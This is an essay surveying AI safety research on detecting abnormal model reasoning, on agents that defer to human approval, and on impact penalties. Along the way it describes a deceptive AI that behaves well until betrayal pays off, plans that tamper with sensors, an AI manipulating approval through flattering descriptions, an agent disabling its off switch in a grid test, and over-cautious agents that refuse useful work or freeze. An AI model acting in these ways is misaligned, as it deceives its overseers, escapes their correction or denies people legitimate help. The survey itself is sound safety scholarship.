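Christiano suggested testing the idea where people already know the right answer. One of his examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart diagonally. In the trusted cases, the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first because a single moving pattern, a glider, travels from one to the other. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

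The research group EleutherAI has run tests of this general kind on language models. In work published in December 2023, it trained "quirky" models to answer correctly if a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb if it began with "Bob". The rule was sometimes right, so the answers alone didn't reveal which method a model had used. The researchers fitted a detector to easy questions with Alice's name and tested it on hard questions with either name. The detector's average AUROC was 0.95 (EleutherAI, 2024). This score is the probability that a detector rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

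A detector could do well on that test just by checking whether the name "Alice" was missing. The researchers therefore made a harder version, with 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the rule of thumb. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the "Alice-like" names. The test used names the detector had not seen and the hardest quarter of the questions.

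Most of the detectors recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it reads a question, and measured how far each new case lay from the trusted ones. A common measure was the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations for the new case, μ is the trusted average, and Σ describes how much the activations vary and which vary together. A large difference matters little if the trusted cases also differ widely in that direction. Other detectors came closer to Christiano's idea of a reason by estimating how much the final "yes" or "no" would change if the researchers replaced one part of the network's activity with its average.

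In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, the best detector that judged each case by itself averaged 0.87. The best detector that could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test cases averaged 0.94. These averages combine near-perfect scores on most tasks with poor ones on a few. EleutherAI also tried its detectors on pictures altered to fool an image classifier. A detector based on activations scored about 0.8 with a standard classifier, but did no better than chance with a classifier built to resist such pictures.

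Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) added a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some of their scores are below, averaged over the detectors, with the best single score in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Whether a city has more people than a given number | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
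| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

No detector worked on every task and model. Some of Llama's scores were low because the model never properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere and science questions, which left little to detect. It did learn to do so on the tasks about city populations and positive and negative texts, but the detectors still did badly on them.

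Using many detectors at once would probably not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations nearly always succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between pairs of methods. Detectors that estimated effects on the final answer were more independent, but combining them with the others in a simple way did not improve detection. They conclude that the techniques may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher. That seems right, though perhaps too optimistic if a planner is searching a million plans for one that passes.

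The results are only loose evidence about Christiano's method. The detectors measured how unusual the activations were, and none had an explanation like π to compare with a new case. Every question in the tests also had a clear answer, so the experiments resemble the tampered camera example and don't test cases like the rebuilt stone.

By accident, over 99% of the correct answers to the science questions were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard set. Even the normal test cases therefore looked very different from the trusted ones, and the detectors could hardly pick out the abnormal ones. But the city questions had a similar imbalance, and the detectors still worked well on Mistral.

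### When the world stops resembling the trusted set

A powerful AI would change the world much more than that. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives an example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025), one of a series of posts, recommended by ARC, about the obstacles to its research. A thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to seize the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. The trusted set contained no such robots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could define "the usual reason" so that it includes this battle and excludes tampering with a camera.

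If the definition is narrow, the alarm sounds whenever something new happens. Matolcsi expects that a thief with a slightly different drill might set it off, while others at ARC thought it would take something more outlandish. He isn't sure they really disagree, because there is no algorithm whose behavior they could disagree about.

If the definition is broad, the alarm may never sound. Consider an AI that behaves well in training because good behavior will help it gain power later. When it betrays its owners, it does so for the same reason, because betrayal is now the best way to gain power. It may also have been doing small, unnoticed harm all along, so that the trusted set already contains some betrayal. Christiano had answered part of this in 2022. During training the AI always concludes that it should tell the truth, so replacing that step with the fixed answer "tell the truth" would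 still explain everything in the trusted set. This simplified explanation fails when the AI decides to lie, which sets off the alarm. This is a good answer if the decision is a separate step that a program can find and replace, but it doesn't help if the trusted set already contains more betrayal than ε allows for.

The trade-off between a narrow and a broad definition gets worse the longer the AI operates. In the first week, most events in the vault still have familiar causes. After some years, the locks, the thieves' tools and the guards' medicines may all be new, many of them designed by AIs. A narrow definition would then flag nearly every plan, including plans to do nothing, and the owner would have to ignore the warnings or turn them off. People could keep adding recent cases to the trusted set, but only cases they can check, and fewer and fewer plans will be simple enough to check.

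Christiano saw an early form of this problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set, then a clever defence against a thief is as abnormal as a hacked camera. His outline suggests two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence succeeds, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there, which is also why they agreed in the trusted set. When a thief tampers with both, the readings agree only because the thief coordinated two separate tricks. The program would look for the common cause of the two readings and require it to be the usual one. Christiano put this idea aside until there was a clearer notion of explanation.

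ARC's later proposal uses the fact that half-finished tampering usually shows. Suppose the program deletes some of the AI's planned actions and asks the predictor what the cameras would show then. If the AI was honestly guarding the diamond, leaving out the step where it locks the door may lead to a theft, but all the cameras will agree that the pedestal is empty. If the AI was tampering, leaving out one trick may make one camera show a diamond while another shows none. Matolcsi calls the idea clever and has several doubts about it:

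- Nobody knows how to do this in a principled way when the plan is in a form that people can't read.
- A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible subsets, though an efficient search may get around this.
- The AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, and then deleting some of its actions may never produce a half-finished trick.
- If a thief is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the defence leaves half the cameras showing a false picture. The honest AI then looks guilty.

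ARC accepts the last of these as a weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

Both repairs would also make the method less useful for keeping plans within the determinate range. The machine that dismantles and rebuilds the diamond would probably pass the two-sensor test, because a diamond is on the pedestal in the morning and the camera and pressure plate agree. The plan also passes when the program deletes the rebuilding step, because every camera then consistently shows an empty pedestal. The original check would stop the machine because it rejects any new cause. A check that looks only for tampering no longer protects people from transformations that happen in plain view and leave their questions without answers.

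Even a precise definition of "abnormal" might not be enough. ARC often studied an easier problem in which a slow, trusted AI defines the right answer, and a fast AI counts as abnormal whenever it would answer differently. The detector has to flag these cases without running the slow AI. Matolcsi compares a strong chess program with a procedure that tries every continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but their computations have so little in common that he can't imagine how comparing them would reveal a deliberately bad move.

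### What ARC has said since

ARC's current plan treats mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope that it will work into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Winer can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. The method is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well at all.

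ARC now mainly works on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without running it on samples. For one simple type of network with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. ARC aims to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, even if it never does so in testing, and then to train the model until the estimated rate is acceptably low. This requires a mathematical definition of a good or bad outcome, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the plan.

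There has been more progress on explanations themselves. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first post in Matolcsi's series, a researcher who had returned to ARC writes that many of the answers are much clearer than a year earlier. In 2025 ARC expected to accept some facts about a network's computation without explaining them, which made it hard to say why "the model tells the truth" shouldn't be one of those facts. It now intends to explain everything purely computational and to accept only facts about the data, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". If this works, it would provide the explanation π that Christiano's method needs. It still wouldn't determine which new causes should set off the alarm, and another ARC researcher had earlier named false alarms among the biggest objections.

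Matolcsi gives ARC's full plan almost no chance of success. But in a footnote to *Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025), he says he has more hope that work on anomaly detection, one part of the plan, will produce techniques useful alongside other safety methods.

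## Asking people before an unprecedented change

The AI can drop a plan when a detector marks it as unclear or a check for abnormal causes raises an alarm. But dropping every such plan would deny treatment to the woman whose neurons are dying, so the determinacy rule allows exceptions that people approve. Deference means that the AI pauses before an exotic transformation and lets people decide. An exotic transformation is a change so unlike past ones that familiar concepts may not apply to its result.

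### A choice instead of a report

The owner of a rebuilt diamond can't say whether it is the same stone. If an AI asks her anyway, she may answer "yes" out of politeness or impatience. The AI could then treat her answer as a fact about rebuilt things in general and apply it to the vault's guard.

The AI should instead ask the owner what she wants: "A machine will take your diamond apart every evening and put the same atoms back every morning. Do you agree to this?" She can answer that even though "Is it the same diamond?" has no answer. A dealer who means to sell the stone may agree, and a widow whose husband gave it to her may refuse, and neither is mistaken about diamonds. Each answer settles only what may happen to one stone and leaves open what "the same" means.

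The owner can still make a bad choice. She may have misunderstood the machine, or she may regret her answer later. But studying the stone further wouldn't show her what she should have said, so the AI can't settle the question by running tests, as it could if it didn't know whether a lock would hold. At best it can predict what the owner would choose, and it wouldn't have her permission even if it predicted her choice with 99% accuracy.

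Formal work on agents that pause or ask for help mostly deals with unfamiliar situations and rarely with concepts that have stopped applying. It does show what pausing requires and how much pausing can guarantee.

### A planner that doubts its instructions

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot. The function scores each outcome, and the robot tries to get the highest score it can. Alice expects dirt paths and lawns, so she rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, which the robot later encounters.

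The robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. It asks how likely she would have been to write this function if her true wishes were such and such:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b × V)

Here V is how well a robot following the stated reward would do in Alice's training environment, as judged by the true reward, and b reflects how good she is at designing rewards. Her training environment contains no lava, so V is the same whether the true reward punishes lava, ignores it or favors it, and the robot can't rule out any of these possibilities.

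It then picks the route with the best worst case. In a made-up example, the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The robot can take three steps, one of them over lava, or go around the lava in six.

| Route | Lava costs 20 | Lava is neutral | Lava is worth 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the lava | −13 | 7 | 27 | 7 | −13 |
| Around it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

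A robot that maximised the average reward would cross the lava, because averaging discards the uncertainty recovered in the first step. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes another cautious option, which is to prefer actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the easy version, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of ground. A robot using the method reliably avoided the lava, while one that took Alice's reward literally often didn't. In a harder version, the robot had no reading for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. With the method, it still mostly avoided the lava if Alice had fitted her reward directly to those numbers. It did much worse if she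 had first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no other label, so it sometimes labeled lava as a target. The vault's planner has the same problem with a reporter that can answer only "yes" or "no".

In this method, a situation is "unfamiliar" when the designer's instructions were never tested on some feature of it, so plausible readings of them disagree. An unfamiliar situation need not be indeterminate, since Alice has a clear view about lava and would give it if the robot asked. The mathematics also assumes that a true reward exists and that the robot hasn't identified it, whereas the owner of a rebuilt diamond may have no view yet. The method might still steer the planner away from the rebuilding machine, because nothing in its training would fix the value of a dismantled stone. But this works only if the features record what happened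 overnight. If they describe only the morning video, the rebuilt stone gets the same score as the original under every plausible reward.

The worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem, but their robot doesn't ask any.

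### Assuming the worst about the world

Alice's robot is unsure what she wants. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, is unsure how the world works. It holds many models of the world and gives each a probability, which it updates as it observes more. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total. If four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, it keeps the first three. It follows the policy π with the best worst case among them:

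π = argmax over π of [ min over kept models ν of V(π, ν) ]

V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π if the model ν is true. A β closer to 1 makes the agent keep more models, including more of the alarming ones.

An agent this cautious might never try anything, so it has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case reward is zero whatever it does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that the mentor chooses the action falls towards zero.

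Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, μ the true model of the world and w(μ) the probability the agent gives it at the start. Then the chance that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ))

where c is a positive number that depends on E. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all reward stops forever. As long as E hasn't happened, both worlds predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can make the agent discard the imaginary one. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps that world among its models. Causing E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either does something else or hands the step to the mentor.

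The theorem holds only if the agent's models include both the true world and the imaginary world. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory. A program must also be able to recognise E within similar limits, and true rewards must always stay above some small positive amount. The agent is an idealisation, since nobody can carry out the calculation except for very simple sets of models.

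It also takes extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is 0.1 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.999999. A long period in which the mentor makes every choice would help a good deal by raising w(μ). At that level of pessimism, the agent also takes seriously many worlds in which something harmless, such as painting the vault green, ends all reward. So "unfamiliar" here means anything without precedent in the agent's history, including welcome events as well as terrible ones.

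This comes closer to the determinacy rule than the robot's doubts about lava do. The guarantee holds even if nobody has defined the event or thought of it. "It has become unclear whether she is alive" is too vague for a program to sort every case exactly, but a sharper and wider event could take its place, such as a machine replacing more than 1% of someone's neurons. The first exotic transformation of each fairly simple kind would then need the mentor. The protection lapses after that, because once the mentor has allowed E and rewards have continued, the evidence rules out the possibility that E ends everything, even though it is no clearer than before whether the patient is the same person.

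The guarantee also covers only the final step. In one of the paper's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns a half. The pessimistic agent comes to favor heads, however high β is, so an observer will eventually become 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. The theorem covers this event too, so a very pessimistic agent will probably let the mentor make the choice that brings the observer to 99%, after its own choices have brought the observer close to that level. An AI could similarly build the machine, fill the canisters and dismiss the guards, and only then ask the owner whether to start.

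### What asking costs in questions

Two papers by Benjamin Plaut and others work out how many questions such an agent needs to ask. The first, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), considers an agent that faces T situations in turn. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, defined as irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step therefore has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps.

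They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even if its mentor would certainly avoid one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking in another. It therefore has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but together they make a catastrophe almost certain.

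The agent can escape this if the mentor's habits are simple enough to learn. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here x and x′ are situations, m(x) is what the mentor would do in x, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. The agent works out what action it would take, then looks for the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks for help again. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning.

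In the later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that have to earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in a world where their actions have lasting effects and nobody can restart them. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the mentor. With n as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

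| Quantity | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in avoiding catastrophe | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Regret in total reward | Not covered | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Number of questions | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

In the long run, the risk beyond the mentor's own and the share of steps at which the agent asks both go to zero, but this can take a very large number of steps. For a million steps, the 2025 formula gives about 32,000 questions if one number describes a situation, 530,000 if it takes ten, and 930,000 if it takes a hundred. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on constant asking when describing a situation takes many numbers, and suggest giving the agent a set of examples to start from. They also acknowledge that the agent has to measure distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations,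 and nobody has one.

"Unfamiliar" here means "far from anything the agent has asked about", so whether the agent asks depends on how it measures distance. If it describes the vault by the position of every atom at nine in the morning, the rebuilt diamond is at distance zero from the original and the agent won't ask. It will ask if its description includes the canisters. It will also ask about many cases where the answer is clear, such as a vault in a country where it hasn't worked before.

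Indeterminate cases also make it harder to assume, as these papers do, that the mentor follows a fixed policy and so always responds the same way to the same situation. The facts help keep a mentor consistent when a question has an answer, but without one, a mentor may reasonably allow the rebuilding on Monday and refuse it on Thursday. Two very similar patients may also reasonably want different things. An agent that applied one patient's decision to the next would be making the choice that deference is supposed to leave to people.

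The methods in both papers also require a mentor who is available when the agent asks. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that deployed systems rarely have an expert on hand when conditions change. It proposes instead a group of models that retrain on their own combined judgment, and tests this on simulated control tasks with problems such as a failed sensor. That may be a good way to recover from a failed sensor, where there is a right action to find, but it can't replace the woman's consent, because agreement among models is not a decision by her.

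An agent can also stop without asking anyone. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes an agent that learns by imitating an expert. It rarely stops in the environment where it trained, and when it acts in a changed environment, it performs as well as the expert would. This requires recordings of experts working in the new environment, such as dashcam footage from an unfamiliar city, but the recordings needn't show which actions the experts took. Nobody could supply such recordings for the first exotic transformation of its kind.

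### Developers' written rules

Anthropic already tells its Claude models when to check with people. It trains them on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants them to behave and asks them to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". According to the document, if Claude has doubts about a task, raising concerns, asking or declining is generally better than taking drastic action by itself. Claude should also have a strong preference for conventional, expected behavior, partly because a chain of plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on, such as that it should dismantle the diamond every night.

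They also advise Claude to raise concerns before it starts, because a half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. In the same way, a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop halfway. This advice is sound for unprecedented changes, because someone whose brain is half replaced is in a poor position to say whether to go on.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document for its own models, addresses misunderstandings such as an assistant deleting all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask questions where appropriate and control side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling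 its effects on the real world.

These passages would make a model ask in many of the cases where it should, but they mostly deal with unclear instructions. The user with the untidy desktop knows whether the files should go and can say so in one short reply. A model could follow them perfectly, confirm that the owner wants her diamond "safe", and still not recognize that dismantling the diamond raises a further question. The preference for conventional behavior is closer to what the determinacy rule needs, because it applies even when the model hasn't noticed any ambiguity.

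Asking too often is also a problem, because people have to stop what they are doing to answer. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to call its supervisor only when the results of earlier calls suggested that help would be useful. In simulations and a study with real users, the robot raised fewer unnecessary alerts, explored more efficiently and gave novices better support without holding back experts. This method suits routine requests because there are many of them to learn from. But the first request to replace someone's neurons has no precedent, and a policy trained to avoid unnecessary alerts might learn to skip it.

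### Whether an answer counts as approval

If the AI does stop and ask, the owner may not understand what she is agreeing to, particularly if the planner found its plan by searching through millions of plans that nobody could follow. The AI could partly address this by describing the plan's effects and leaving out the mechanism. People often approve things without understanding how they work. Patients accept an anaesthetic, for example, because they know what it will do to them.

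But effects are hard to describe when ordinary words no longer clearly apply, and even a true description can mislead. "All the organs work" leaves out that the mirrored dog can't eat. One safeguard is to check the owner's understanding before counting her answer. If the AI asks the diamond's owner what she would find in the vault at midnight and she says "my diamond", she hasn't understood the plan, and her "yes" shouldn't count. This check catches only the misunderstandings that someone thought to test for, so it would have missed the problem with the dog's diet.

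Cohen and Hutter also worry that a mentor who supervises an agent and steps in at signs of danger may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the sequence is so complicated that the mentor would never carry it out by accident. In their own design, the mentor chooses actions instead of judging the agent's proposals. This makes ignorance much less dangerous, since people who can't think of a strange plan won't carry it out. But it also means nobody offers the woman the artificial neurons unless a human mentor thinks of them first.

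The AI also chooses how to describe its plan to the people it asks. "I will restore your diamond every morning" and "I will destroy your diamond every evening" could describe the same plan. If the AI scores well whenever people approve, it will search for persuasive descriptions as well as good plans, and it could win approval without saying anything false. Askell and colleagues offer a test: it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that would upset the person if they found out. This test relies on the AI applying it honestly.

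Designers could rely less on the planning AI's honesty by having a separate system, one that gains nothing from approval, describe the plan to the owner. That system could write several descriptions, including the least flattering accurate one, and the AI could go ahead only if the owner agrees under all of them. An owner who accepts a plan described as "restore" but rejects the same plan described as "destroy" hasn't made up her mind, so her "yes" to the first shouldn't count. This is one of the better replies to the objections, but it can't undo subtle influence on what she wanted before anyone asked, and the separate system still needs honest information about the plan.

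Waiting for an answer, or accepting a refusal, isn't always safe. If the woman says "no" to the artificial neurons, she will die of her disease. If the AI waits too long for her answer, she may lose the ability to give one. Askell and colleagues write more generally that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe. An AI's users can also lose their lead over less careful competitors because of a delay. So the AI has to describe what happens after a "no" as carefully as what happens after a "yes", and it should ask while both options are still open.

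Formal methods also depend on the choice of default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a worst case means little without something to compare it with. If their robot compares every route with staying where it is, it will tend to stay put when it is very unsure, which is sensible on a lawn but disastrous on a railway line. In their trials, the robot did best when it compared routes with its usual behavior in training, though they expected the right comparison to depend on the situation. Designers of an AI that asks permission have to decide in advance what it does while it waits. If it is caring for a patient, for example, keeping the patient stable is a better default than doing nothing.

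It may also be unclear whose approval counts. The diamond has one owner, and the woman can speak for herself before the treatment begins. But suppose an AI proposes to release a machine that repairs neurons and spreads from person to person. Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's "principals" (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users), whose instructions it gives weight to, from everyone else, whose interests it should still consider. This works well for most tasks, where the main question is whose instructions to follow. Asking only the principals would be wrong for the spreading machine, since a user could approve a change to the brains of neighbours who have never heard of it.

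Asking the people a change would affect gives a clear answer when the change is a treatment that stays in one body. For the machine that spreads, it would give a veto to every person on Earth, including infants, who can't answer. A vote would avoid the deadlock, but it would let a majority impose a change that makes it unclear whether the minority are still alive. People have never agreed on a procedure for such decisions, and an AI that picked one would again be making a choice that belonged to them. The cautious course is therefore to treat the lack of an agreed procedure as a refusal, at least when the change can't be confined to those who want it.

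Asking afterwards doesn't help. The woman may sincerely say she is glad she had the treatment, but that doesn't settle whether the person who went into the hospital has approved.

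## How the rule differs from limits on impact

Some older proposals use an impact limit, which penalizes or caps how much an AI changes the world or its own options compared with a baseline. The limit is meant to keep the AI from making large changes of any kind, whether or not they leave a human question without an answer.

Arbital explains limits on impact with the example of an AI that is asked to fill a cauldron. The AI builds a self-replicating robot that fills the cauldron and then floods the towns nearby. People would have to write down most of what they value to forbid every such disaster by name. But "big" may be much easier to define than "bad", and an AI that avoids every big effect, or checks it with the user, will avoid the big bad ones too. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), methods for limiting impact usually penalise departures from a baseline,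 often a world where the agent takes no action.

### Three measures of change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI this goal:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, which has an upper bound, R is the impact penalty, which has no upper bound, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The baseline is a world where nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. To make sure such a world is possible, the starting signal would pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its forecasts for the case where the signal gets through (X) with its forecasts for the case where it doesn't (¬X).

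Almost anything an AI does will change the world somehow. If it gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, it may swing a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as a large impact, because nobody could have predicted it. So they compare probabilities, and only for a long list of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that with millions or billions of variables, no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. In one version, the penalty is the largest difference in probability for any combination w of their values:

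R = max over w of |P(w | X) − P(w | ¬X)|

An AI designed to limit its impact would refuse some very useful work, such as aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, because a hit would change nearly every variable. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each supplying one of the laser's coordinates. Each is designed to consider only worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying the correct coordinate has little impact. In fact both AIs are switched on, and the laser hits. The determinacy rule allows the plan without this trick, because it will be clear afterwards that everyone is alive.

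Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure what an agent can no longer bring about. Once it has broken a vase, it can't reach any situation where the vase is whole. Let reach(x, y) be how easily the agent can get from situation x to situation y, on a scale from 0 to 1. If s is the current situation, s′ is the baseline and there are N possible situations, the penalty is

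d(s, s′) = (1/N) × sum over y of max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

This is called relative reachability. The agent subtracts β × d from its reward at every step. With a suitable β, it will walk around a vase, because the detour lowers its reward only slightly, but it will still break eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines for impact penalties on small grid maps. When the baseline was the starting situation, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it is irreversible. Another baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In that test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. When the penalty also covered reversible changes, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have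 broken in the baseline. Both problems disappeared when the researchers compared each action with doing nothing at that one step.

Another test compared relative reachability with a simpler measure, which considers only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. The agent had to push a box out of its way. Under the simpler measure, pushing the box aside and jamming it into a corner both received the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter route and jammed it. With relative reachability, it took the longer route and left the box where someone could still move it.

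Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace situations with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal. With ∅ as doing nothing, the agent's adjusted reward is

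reward(s, a) − λ × [sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

The penalty compares each action with a baseline of doing nothing at the current step. It counts gains in ability as well as losses, and one of Turner and colleagues' five grid maps shows why. In that map, the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage doing so. The agent with the full penalty left the switch alone and also passed the other four tests. Relative reachability failed the switch test and the vase test, and an agent with no penalty failed three. But Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains, so the experiment is better evidence for those two choices than for replacing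 situations with goals.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a set of much larger game worlds based on the Game of Life. They counted any damage to green patterns, which the task reward ignored, as a side effect. With only one randomly generated goal in the penalty, the agent earned 11% more reward than an unpenalised agent on one task and caused 61% fewer side effects. On another task, it caused only about a quarter fewer. When they made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

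In SafeLife, at least, some penalty strengths kept the agent from acting recklessly but still let it do useful work. With a powerful AI, one could search for such a strength by starting with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then gradually weakening it. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million adjustments and become dangerous at the next.

### Penalties for agents that use tools

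Language models that work as agents can change files, bookings and bank accounts, and they sometimes change more than they should. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks. The models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved the goal.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to such agents. They replaced the random goals with a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, and a₀ is a cautious default action:

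score(a) = usefulness(a) − λ × sum over i of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Each qᵢ is one overseer's rating of an action. The system raises λ after a violation and lowers it after safe actions, so that the long-run rate of violations approaches a target people have chosen. In one of the MACHIAVELLI text games, which reward players for ambition and record their ethical violations, five small models rated a larger model's choices on criteria such as harm and honesty. With a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0.

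Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method needs a default action known to be safe, and that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The first exotic transformation of its kind would be a very rare event. The overseers also rate actions by human concepts such as honesty, so this version of the penalty depends on those concepts in a way that a penalty based on random goals doesn't.

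*RLVP* (2026) moves further from a general measure of change. It describes training agents with a penalty for breaking particular rules, such as not changing data before reading it. On a benchmark that a small model rarely solved, the penalty reduced the model's harmful actions about sixfold and made no significant difference to its success.

In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label each tool by its effect and train small models to get the user's confirmation before any destructive call. They count sending an email as destructive because the recipients will have read it. The models learned to ask for confirmation with the tools they trained on, but this behavior transferred only partly to new tools.

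*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) blocks a tool call unless a handwritten list of tool effects includes a way to undo it. In simulated customer service, this raised the average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject, and the stronger agents often did worse. These rewards don't directly measure how much harm the blocking prevented.

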